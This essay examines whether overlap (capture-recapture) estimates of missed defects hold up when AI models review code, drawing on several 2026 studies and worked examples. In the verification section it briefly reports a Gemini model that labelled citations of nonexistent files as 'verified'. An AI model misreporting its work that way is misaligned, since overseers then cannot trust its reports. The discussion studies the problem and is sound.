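A second human reader costs about as much as the first, and the NASA experiments suggested that overlap estimates need at least four readers. Extra readings by AI reviewers are cheaper. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, eight models reviewed code changes that each contained a known security flaw. Running four of them (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 sol, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna) cost about $1.80 per change in total, and the slowest of the four averaged 3.3 minutes.

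AI reviewers are also easy to keep from influencing each other. The study ran each one in its own container, with no access to the project's history or the web. A coordinator can get much the same effect by running all the models before anyone comments.

AI reviewers that never communicate can still miss the same defects, which makes the estimate of missed defects too low. This happens most with repeated runs of one model, and often with different models too. A model and a person tend to find different defects, which makes the estimate too high.

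### Repeated runs of one model

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had coding agents look for defects in 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. An agent auditing a whole project at once reported only a handful of findings, so the researchers divided the code into 740 parts and ran a separate session on each. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the whole audit ten times.

On average, a run produced 2,636 distinct findings, and a second run also reported about 57% of them. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total from two such runs is 2,636/0.57, or about 4,600. The two runs together list about 3,800 findings, so the estimate implies that about 850 remain. The other eight runs turned up about 3,700 more, over four times that number.

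Some of those 3,700 must be false alarms. A panel of AI judges confirmed 89% of a sample from Luna's first run, excluding those it couldn't decide on, but findings that appear in only one run in ten are probably less reliable. Even if half of them were false, the two-run estimate would still have been much too low.

Running the AI model more often doesn't solve this. Paina and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which every finding has the same chance of appearing in any run, which is also what M0 assumes. After ten runs, it estimated a total of 7,577 findings, only 105 more than the runs had already found, even though the last five runs alone had added 1,783. The model that fitted best had a stable core of findings that most runs report and an unlimited number of rare ones. That model has no finite total, so an estimate of the total from repeated runs depends mostly on the choice of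 formula.

The vulnerability study allows a direct check, because it used 265 changes with one known flaw in each. A finding counted only if it explained the flaw's cause. The study reports how many flaws each reader found and, for some pairs, how many only one of the two found. That is enough to calculate an overlap estimate and compare it with the truth:

| Readers | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
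|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol, general and security set-ups | 148 and 126 | 117 | 2 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, general and security set-ups (260 changes) | 192 and 212 | 181 | 2 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol | 148 and 202 | 144 | 2 | 59 |

In the first two rows, one model worked under two quite different sets of instructions and tools, one of them built for security reviews. The third row compares two successive models from one company, and the older model found only four flaws that the newer one missed. In all three cases a manager would have concluded that the readers had found nearly everything.

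The odds ratios in these rows are about 45, 20 and 37. The ratio is 1 for independent readers and was about 9 in the invented module of easy and hard defects. Trying odds ratios of 0.5 and 2, as one might for two people, would fall far short of covering the error.

### Different models

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so they may miss the same flaws. The four best reviewers in the vulnerability study (Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5) came from different companies, and each found about three quarters of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed about one flaw in common, but they missed 24.

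For those four lists, the capture-recapture model Mt estimates that no flaws were missed. The other four AI models added one flaw, leaving 23 that no AI model found. An estimator based on how many new flaws each extra reader finds would probably also have been too low, since the extra readers found almost none.

Shared training data is one possible explanation. Some flaws may be too hard for any current reviewer, and the scoring criteria may have been too strict for others. A single AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, decided what counted as a catch, so it may also have rejected some correct findings. The study can't separate these causes. All of them except scoring errors leave real flaws undiscovered, and an overlap estimate doesn't reveal those flaws.

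PROBE also found that different models tend to catch the same defects. Another model found a defect 87% of the time when all nine Luna runs in a set had found it, and 5% of the time when none had. If the models' catches had been random within each type of defect, the rate would have stayed between 12% and 17%.

The case study *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) seems to contradict this. For about two months, a software team had two to four models review each piece of work separately, and a person then reconciled their reports. Stone analysed 18 of these reviews, which involved eight model versions from five companies and produced 154 confirmed defects. Of these defects, 87 were each found by only one model. Two models that read the same code typically agreed on little more than a third of their combined findings.

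Low agreement like this raises the estimate of missed defects. Only one model found each of 87 defects, two models found each of another 43, and an average of about 3.3 models read the code that held each defect. From these figures, Chao's formula gives an estimate of about 60 defects missed by the whole panel. The estimate is rough because the number of readers varied between reviews. Stone's headline result is that no single model caught more than about 64% of the confirmed defects. That percentage leaves out the defects that the whole panel missed, so the true catch rates were lower.

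The two studies' results probably differ because the studies asked for different things. In the vulnerability study, a judge looked for one serious flaw in each change. Stone's reviewers could report anything from a severe failure to a minor weakness, and two models may notice the same small defect when only one reports it. Such differences in reporting reduce the overlap but don't show that the models would miss different serious defects. The sample is also small and comes from one organisation, and a Claude model drafted the answer keys while other Claude models were among the reviewers. For a team worried about serious defects, the vulnerability study is the better guide.

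Stone's data offer some reassurance about a model that reviews its own code. In several reviews, a Claude model read code that the same model family had written in a separate session. It missed some defects that other companies' models caught, but it was the only reviewer to catch six others. These cases are too few to show whether such a reviewer is better or worse than an outside one.

### A model beside a person

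If models miss the same defects, the obvious remedy is to pair one with a person. Paina and colleagues compared the agents' findings with 2,457 defects that were in the 20 projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best of the ten models found 20.8% of these defects. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a defect that the maintainers fixed.

Most of the unmatched findings were still real defects. The panel of judges confirmed 84% of a sample of them. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and the two agreed on 93% of the findings that both had decided. The researcher was unsure about 43 of the 180, so the true share of real defects could be somewhat lower.

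The two lists therefore overlap very little. A Luna run reported 2,774 findings on average and matched about 187 of the maintainers' 2,457. Treating the run and the maintainers as two readers gives an estimate of 2,774 × 2,457/187, or about 36,000 defects in the 20 projects. That is about 32 per thousand lines, more than three times the top of the usual range for released software. Replacing the maintainers with a second run of the same model on the same code lowers the estimate to 4,600, about an eighth as many.

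Agents and maintainers found different mixes of defects. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' repairs. Missing branches for a supported kind of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the repairs. Maintainers also repaired more defects that appear only on a particular platform or when somebody looks at the output, as one would expect, since they hear from users and the agents mostly read code.

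Estimating each type of defect separately works for a pair of specialists, but it wouldn't help much here because Luna and the maintainers find different defects even within the same type. Within a typical type, two Luna runs overlapped about six times as much as a Luna run and the maintainers did, and the ratio was at least 2.9 in every type with enough data.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a module has 100 defects that only a model can see and 50 that only a person can see, and each reader finds all of its own kind. Together they have found all 150 defects, but their lists don't overlap, so Chapman's formula estimates a total of 101 × 51 − 1, or 5,150. If the coordinator wrongly merges five pairs of reports, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 100 × 50/5, or 1,000. The estimate here depends on clerical errors, not on how many defects are left.

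It also becomes unclear what the estimate counts. Paina and colleagues calculate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid defects that agents report would stay unfixed for at least ten years. Some of those matter but have gone unnoticed, while many are probably not worth fixing. The 36,000 includes both flaws that would trouble users and flaws that almost nobody will ever encounter, so it doesn't show how much work remains.

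The maintainers' list came from 18 months of use, testing and repair, not from reviewing the same code at the same time as the agents. A person and a model who read the same pull request would probably agree more often. The error should be in the same direction but could be much smaller.

### Catch rates scored against human comments

The same mismatch distorts published catch rates for AI reviewers. For *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 pull requests with their human review comments and tested eight models on 100 of the requests. When the models saw little more than the changed lines, they raised 21% to 31% of the issues that the human reviewers had raised.

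A judge model sorted each AI comment into one of three groups. "Confirmed" comments matched a human comment, "fabricated" ones were wrong about the code, and "plausible" ones were correct but matched no human comment. Plausible comments didn't count as catches, even if they described a serious defect that every human reviewer had missed.

Suppose a set of changes contains 40 defects, of which people find 20 and a model finds 20, with 6 in common. The model's true catch rate is 50%, but its score against the list of defects people found is 6/20, or 30%. By the same measure the people score 100%, because the list consists of their own comments. The model's score equals its catch rate only if it is as likely to find the defects on the list as the ones missing from it, which is the independence assumption again. The list may also contain comments that aren't about defects.

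Kumar tested nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the 21% to 31% is out of date for AI reviewers. PROBE and the vulnerability study cover newer models but use different material. Grok 4.6 reached 78% on known vulnerabilities. PROBE's answer key, like Kumar's, consists of what people happened to find, and the newer models still matched at most about a fifth of it. Better models find more defects, but they don't necessarily agree more with people.

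Other benchmarks handle the problem more openly. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) scores models on one known defect per change and acknowledges that the change may contain others. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* goes further by including both caught and missed defects, though it still leaves out misses that were never discovered.

### An estimate from an empty list

Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, applies an overlap estimate to a paper that AI tools helped to write. Claude wrote a draft and ChatGPT audited it. The audit found 12 problems, including a false citation and an arithmetic error, and Claude had caught none of them while writing. The lists had no overlap, so Calboreanu used Chapman's correction:

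$$\hat{N} = \frac{(0+1)(12+1)}{0+1} - 1 = 12$$

When one list is empty, Chapman's formula returns the length of the other, so the estimated number of missed defects is always zero. An estimate of 12 with 12 problems found is therefore not evidence of a complete review. The estimate would have been 3 if ChatGPT had found 3 problems, and 500 if it had found 500.

Strangely, the review looks most complete when the first reader finds nothing. If Claude had caught one problem that ChatGPT missed, the estimate would have been 2 × 13 − 1, or 25. With three such problems it would have been 51.

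Calboreanu notes that the confidence interval is extremely wide, but a summary table in the same paper lists the estimate of 12 as "strong" evidence that one audit pass is not enough. The estimate does not support that conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. Later audits of the paper did find more problems, although some of these may have come from rewriting.

Claude was also not a reader in the sense the method requires, because it wrote the text and never produced a list of errors from a separate reading. A writer who leaves 12 errors in a draft has not corrected any of them, so the overlap was bound to be zero. An author's own work can't serve as one of the lists, and nobody should calculate an estimate when any list is empty or when the overlap is only one or two defects.

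### Making the estimate safer

Each model should count as one reader, however often it runs. A team that runs one model three times can merge the three lists to find more defects, without treating the overlap between them as evidence that few remain. Four runs of one model don't meet the four-reader threshold, and four models from different companies may not either, since the threshold came from experiments with people.

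Using different models is still worthwhile, and Mahmud and Stone both recommend it over running one model again. Different instructions can help too. In the vulnerability study, Anthropic's security set-up found 6 of the 23 flaws that all eight models had missed under ordinary instructions, including three involving operations that run at the same time. Its reports contained 14 to 32 findings each, which somebody would have to read. These measures reduce the number of missed defects, but the table above shows that changing the instructions doesn't make two readings independent.

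Planted defects can show how dependent the readers are, because the team knows how many of them no reader found. Suppose two models read code with 40 planted defects. Both catch 20 of them, each alone catches another 5, and neither catches the last 10. The overlap formula estimates the number missed as 5 × 5/20, or 1.25. The true number is 8 times that, so the odds ratio is 8. Among the real defects, both models find 16 and each alone finds 4. The formula gives 4 × 4/16, or 1 missed defect, and multiplying by the odds ratio from the planted defects raises the estimate to 8.

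Error seeding gives the same answer directly, since finding 24 real defects and 30 of 40 planted ones implies a total of 32 real defects. But the team can apply the odds ratio to later reviews by the same two models without planting defects every time. The ratio is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 34 in this example, so estimating it well takes planted defects from many reviews. It will probably also be somewhat low, because AI models tend to find planted defects more easily than real ones. With a new model in the panel, the team has to measure the ratio again.

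The lists should contain only verified findings, which matters more with AI reviewers than with people. In PROBE, the judges confirmed between 64% and 95% of findings, depending on the model. Suppose two models list 30 findings each. The 10 they share are all real, but 8 of the other 20 on each list are false. With the false findings included, the estimate of missed defects is 20 × 20/10, or 40. Without them, it is 12 × 12/10, or about 14.

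Whoever verifies the findings should check them against the code and not rely on a model's own assurance. Stone describes a Gemini model that cited nonexistent files under the label "verified". Agreement between models shouldn't count as proof either. In Paina and colleagues' study, findings reported by all ten Luna runs matched the maintainers' repairs 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for a single run. Keeping only repeated findings is a sensible way to shorten a list, but it removes every defect that only one reader found, and the jackknife estimate of remaining defects then falls to zero.

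Verifying and matching the findings will probably take more effort than the readings. The ten Luna runs cost about $150, and having a model work out which of their 27,737 findings described the same defect cost $1,007. Matching findings by location is unreliable. In about two thirds of the misses in the vulnerability study, the model reported something in a file that held the flaw but gave a different cause. Merging reports by file would wrongly count many of those reports as describing the flaw.

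## Deciding whether to review again

An estimate of missed defects is useful only if it can change what the team does next. El-Emam and Laitenberger quote Wohlin and Runeson, who give the choices as "continue, do rework, or review some more". A fourth choice is to add a different kind of check, such as running the program on awkward inputs.

Most teams continue without a second review. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of those questioned had never inspected anything a second time. At AT&T, some modules went ahead even though another inspection was recommended on the basis of the inspection data. An estimate is therefore useful only if it leads to better decisions than always accepting the work after the first review.

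El Emam and colleagues describe two thresholds a team can set. One is a minimum catch rate for the review, and the other is a maximum number of defects left per thousand lines. They can disagree, as in these two invented modules of 500 lines each:

| | Found | Estimated total | Catch rate | Left per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 30 | 40 | 75% | 20 |
| Module B | 3 | 8 | 38% | 10 |

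Module A meets the 57% threshold for catch rate but fails the density threshold of 15 defects per thousand lines, while module B does the opposite. Module A's reviewers did well, so the problem is the code. Thirty repairs in 500 lines will probably introduce new defects, and rewriting the worst parts may take less work than reviewing them again. Module B needs another reader, if anything, but its estimate is very rough because it is based on three findings.

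If additional reviewers would miss the same defects, a different kind of check makes sense. The AI reviewers tested for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* spent 8% of their steps running code. Their odds of catching a defect were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or running the program. Another reading of the same lines is unlikely to help much with defects that aren't visible there.

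### What each mistake costs

Suppose a second review takes 6 hours and finds half the defects that the first one missed. Repairing a defect takes 1 hour now and 8 hours after release, so each one caught saves 7 hours. The second review therefore saves 3.5 hours of repair for every defect the first one missed, and it saves more time than it takes if the first review missed at least two.

If the team believes that one defect remains when there are ten, it accepts the code and misses the 29 hours that a second review would have saved. If it believes that ten remain when there is one, it reviews again and loses 2.5 hours. However large the overestimate, a needless review loses at most 6 hours, and its findings will suggest that the estimate was too high. The team won't discover an underestimate until testers or users find the defects.

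This can be reversed for a prototype that the team will soon throw away, where an escaped defect does almost no harm. Waiting for a reviewer also delays the work, and people who are repeatedly sent back to clean code will start ignoring the estimates.

The team should also base its decision on the average of the plausible numbers of missed defects, rather than the most likely one. If the first review is equally likely to have missed 0, 1 or 8 defects, a team using the middle value, 1, would accept the code. But the average is 3, and a second review would take 6 hours and save 10.5 on average. The plausible range usually extends further above the single estimate than below it, so a team that looks only at that estimate will accept code too often.

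Limits on the estimate help in deciding whether to review again. The two readers who each listed 20 defects, 10 of them in common, found 30 of an estimated 40. The limits on that estimate are 31 and 65, so their catch rate is an estimated 75% but could be anywhere from 46% to 97%. If the threshold is 70%, the code passes on the estimate, but the data are weak evidence that it should. El-Emam and Laitenberger suggest that researchers work on estimating the probability that the number of defects is above a threshold, which would suit the decision better.

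### Judging estimators by their decisions

An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a team accepts a document without another review if reviewers have found more than 57% of its defects. If they find 20 of 30 defects and the formula estimates a total of 24, the estimated catch rate is 83% and the true rate is 67%. Both are above the threshold, so the team is right to accept the document. If they had found only 15 and the estimate were still 24, the estimated rate would be 63% and the true rate 50%, so the team would wrongly accept it.

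El-Emam and Laitenberger therefore scored estimators by decision accuracy, the share of reviews in which the estimate leads to the same decision as the true number would. They simulated 1,000 reviews for each of 48 combinations of reviewer skill and defect difficulty, with two reviewers reading a document that contained 30 defects. They used two thresholds for the share of defects caught, 57% (the average in the literature) and 70%.

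With two reviewers, most of the estimators often failed to give any answer, which left the jackknife and Chapman's formula. The jackknife was useless at the lower threshold of 57%. It estimates the total as the number of defects found plus half the number that only one reviewer found. That total is at most 1.5 times the number found, so the estimated catch rate is never below 67% and the jackknife can never recommend another review. In all 48 conditions, it did exactly as well as always accepting without another review.

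Chapman's formula did better than the "always accept" policy in 39 conditions, equally well in one, and worse in eight, by at most 9 percentage points. El-Emam and Laitenberger therefore recommend it for two reviewers, though they concede that in many conditions it was right less than 70% of the time.

Their figures can also be used to compare Chapman's formula with always reviewing again. In 38 of the 48 conditions, the simulated pair usually fell short of 57%, and in all 38, always reviewing again would have been right more often than using the formula. For example, with two equally skilled, average reviewers and a third of the defects very hard to find, the formula led to the right decision in 22% of reviews, while always reviewing again would have been right in 88%. Most of the formula's mistakes in these conditions were decisions not to review again, the more expensive kind.

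A two-reader estimate is worth calculating mainly when the team can't guess whether the pair has reached the threshold. A team whose records show that its pairs rarely reach it should add a reader every time. If they nearly always reach it, the formula will mostly cause needless reviews. A high threshold also helps, because an estimate that is somewhat too low can still lead to another review. With a 70% threshold, Chapman's formula reached 70% accuracy in 16 conditions, compared with eight at the lower threshold.

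### Asking the reviewers

The 30 Bosch engineers guessed what share of the defects they had caught, with a median relative error of zero. El Emam and colleagues tested using these guesses to decide whether to review again. They found this almost never worse than always accepting the work without another review, and much better when thresholds were strict. They also cite a 1985 study by Selby, in which code readers' guesses correlated strongly (0.79) with the share of defects they had found.

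A team can use one reader's guess about how many defects there are, and a second reader's findings can show that the guess is too low, even if nobody does a formal calculation. Suppose reader A has found 15 defects and A's guess implies a total of 20. If reader B then finds 3 that A missed, the team has found 18 of the estimated 20. If B finds 8 that A missed, the team has found 23, so A's guess was too low.

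It's hard to argue that the formulas are worth the extra work with one or two reviewers. A guess takes a minute, while a formula needs separate defect lists and somebody to match them. In the NASA documents, the jackknife's median error with two readers was −52%. El Emam and colleagues say they didn't compare the guesses with formulas, and the Bosch modules held planted defects, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone proposing a formula for a small team should have to show that it is more accurate than a guess.

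The argument for the formulas is stronger with four or more readers, or when somebody has a reason to want a particular answer. A quarter of the Bosch guesses were at least 25% too low. For example, a reader who has found six of a module's ten defects and guesses a total of 7.5 thinks that one or two remain when there are four. A team can record readers' guesses before calculating anything. If the guess and the formula lead to different decisions, that is a good reason to get another reader.

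### Stopping a crowd test

In crowd testing, a manager can reconsider whether to continue as reports arrive. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* describes iSENSE, a tool that updates its estimate of total defects after each batch of about eight reports. In the paper's example, six batches contain 22 sightings of 12 different defects, 7 of which appear in only one batch. An estimator that allows for differences in both testers and defects estimates 24 defects in total, so testing continues.

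The tool closes the test once the number of defects found reaches the estimated total and the estimate has stayed the same for two batches in a row. Without the second condition, the tool occasionally stopped far too early. The estimate is close to the number found only when very few defects have been reported just once, so the tool stops roughly when the crowd has reported nearly every known defect at least twice.

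In 218 past tests from a large Chinese platform, with 46,434 reports, the median test closed with 100% of its defects found and 30% of the reports saved. Managers can choose a lower target, and at 80% the median test found 89% of the defects and saved 53% of the reports. The defect percentages are shares of the defects that the crowd eventually reported, not of all the defects in the software. The share found also varied a lot between tests, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points.

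A team could imitate this by adding AI readers one at a time until the estimate settles. But if the readers are repeated runs of one model, the estimate may settle because the runs tend to miss the same defects.

### A count of defects is not a risk

Suppose a program has ten defects that each affect 1 user in 10,000, and one on the sign-in screen that affects 1 in 20. The ten together affect at most 0.1% of users, while the sign-in defect affects 5%, at least fifty times as many. An estimate of the number of missed defects gives the ten more weight because it counts every defect equally.

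A different estimate comes closer to the risk. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It takes the number of defects that users have met exactly once, s, and divides it by the total number of encounters with defects, n:

$$\text{chance that the next encounter is with a new defect} \approx \frac{s}{n}$$

Suppose 1,000 people try a beta version, and crash reports record 500 encounters with 40 different defects, 15 of which occurred once. Then about 3% (15/500) of further encounters will be with defects that nobody has met yet. This is because if we set aside each of the 500 records in turn, its defect is missing from the other 499 in 15 cases.

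Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose basing release decisions on this estimate. They show that it is too high on average, which is the safer direction, but it can be too low for a particular release. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29% and the true probability 28%, but the estimate was at or above the true probability in only 53% of samples. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%. They suggest adding a margin for sampling error.

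The word "user" in the title can also mislead, because n counts encounters rather than users. In the example, 1,000 users had 500 encounters, so a new user's chance of meeting an undiscovered defect is about 15/1,000, or 1.5%. If each user had met five defects, the same 3% per encounter would mean up to 15% per user. It is safer to report s divided by the number of users.

The method needs automatic records, such as crash reports, that show how often users run into each defect. A public bug tracker doesn't provide this, because people usually report a defect once, however many users it affects. The estimate also counts a crash and a misaligned button equally.

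Reviews don't produce this kind of data, because a defect that all four readers find is easy to notice but isn't necessarily one that many users will meet. The same arithmetic can be used to predict what another reader would add. In the earlier example, each of the four readers found an average of 3 defects that nobody else did. A fifth reader of the same kind would probably add about 3 more, worth 21 hours at 7 hours each. This forecast doesn't depend on how many defects are too hard for all of the readers to find, so it can't justify accepting the code.

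To account for risk, the team can grade each defect by the harm it would do and the share of users who would encounter it. El Emam and colleagues suggest basing the decision on severe defects alone. A single review will rarely find enough severe defects for an estimate, but it is still informative if, for example, two of five were each found by only one reader.

### Whether people must review AI-written code

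In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus argues that mandatory human review of agents' code should end. He thinks people approve such code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives little assurance. Review also takes 10% to 15% of developers' time at large organisations, and people can't keep up as agents write more. He would have other agents review the code and keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel designs and regulated code.

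However, Rahman and colleagues report that open-source projects generally permit AI help but require disclosure and an accountable person. Accountability is a reason for human approval regardless of how many defects AI reviewers catch. The dispute over missed defects is narrower and concerns how many of the defects that AI reviewers miss would be caught by a person.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* gives a rough estimate of how many defects human review catches that an agent misses. Its benchmark has 1,000 defects from open-source projects, half caught by human reviewers before merging and half discovered later. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, listed 71.9% of them among its first five comments. Adding the defects the original reviewers had caught brings the total to 82.1%, so people had caught about 10 of the roughly 28 defects per 100 that the agent missed. Reviewers had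 caught half of the benchmark's defects because of how the researchers chose them, so the 10 could easily be higher or lower in a real project.

Agents are improving quickly. The best result five months earlier was 47.7%, and newer models have come out since. But scores fell by up to 25.5% on two large private code bases, partly because fewer of their defects were visible in the changed lines. The researchers would skip human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

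A reviewer can find a defect and still accept the patch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the task didn't require the missing behavior. A team that tests an AI reviewer with planted defects should therefore count how many it blocked as well as how many it mentioned.

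Monperrus proposes catching missed defects by requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes in. That helps less than it seems to, because all eight models tested missed the same 23 of 265 security flaws. The evidence from practice is mixed. Agents' changes in open-source projects had higher odds of needing a fix, as described earlier. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-labeled change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they may have been busier. The researchers call the bug-fix result only suggestive, since they couldn't tell whether the fix concerned the same code.

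In a longer version of his paper, Monperrus concedes that without a controlled benchmark, comparisons of agents with people rest on "proxy evidence". He proposes measuring the share of planted defects that agents catch and the share of defects that escape. A team can also measure what people add by giving human reviewers changes with planted defects that the AI reviewer missed.

The team in the audit example has 300 small changes and 100 large ones a quarter. Suppose its AI reviewer misses 4 real defects in the small changes and 26 in the large ones, and a person catches 40% of the missed defects. Reading the small changes at 10 minutes each takes 50 hours and catches 1 or 2 defects, or about 31 hours per defect. Reading the large ones at 40 minutes each takes 67 hours and catches about 10, or about 6 hours per defect. If catching a defect saves 7 hours, human review is worthwhile for the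 large changes but not for the small ones. It would still be worthwhile for a small change to the payment code, where catching one defect could save far more than 7 hours.

On the evidence so far, missed defects are a good reason to keep human review of large or consequential changes, but a weak reason to require it for every change. The team should recalculate when the model changes, since a better AI reviewer leaves fewer defects for people to find.

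### What to report

To judge the estimate, a reader needs to know the exact version and size of what the reviewers read, which people or models reviewed it, and whether they worked separately. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, warns that approval counts and elapsed times don't show what a reviewer read. It recommends asking reviewers what they examined and what they left to automated tests.

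The report should then give the raw counts, including the overlap or the planted defects caught, along with any doubtful matches and the formula, which the team should choose beforehand. It should give the number of missed defects with its limits, because a total looks more accurate than it is. It also needs the probable direction of the error, how past estimates compared with the defects that later escaped, and how serious the findings were. Last come the threshold and the decision. For the two lists of 20 that share 10, a report might read:

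Two people separately read all 500 lines of version 4.2 of the billing module without running the code. Each found 20 defects, and 10 of these were the same, so they found 30 in all. Two of the 30 would have corrupted customer records. Using Chapman's formula, which we chose beforehand, we estimate that they missed 9 defects, with limits of 1 and 35. The true number is probably higher, because some defects are much harder to find than others, and because in six of our last ten reviews more defects escaped than we estimated. We estimate that the readers caught 77% of the defects, which is above our threshold of 70%, but the rate could be as low as 46%. Before accepting the module, we will run it on last year's invoices and have a third person read the refund code.
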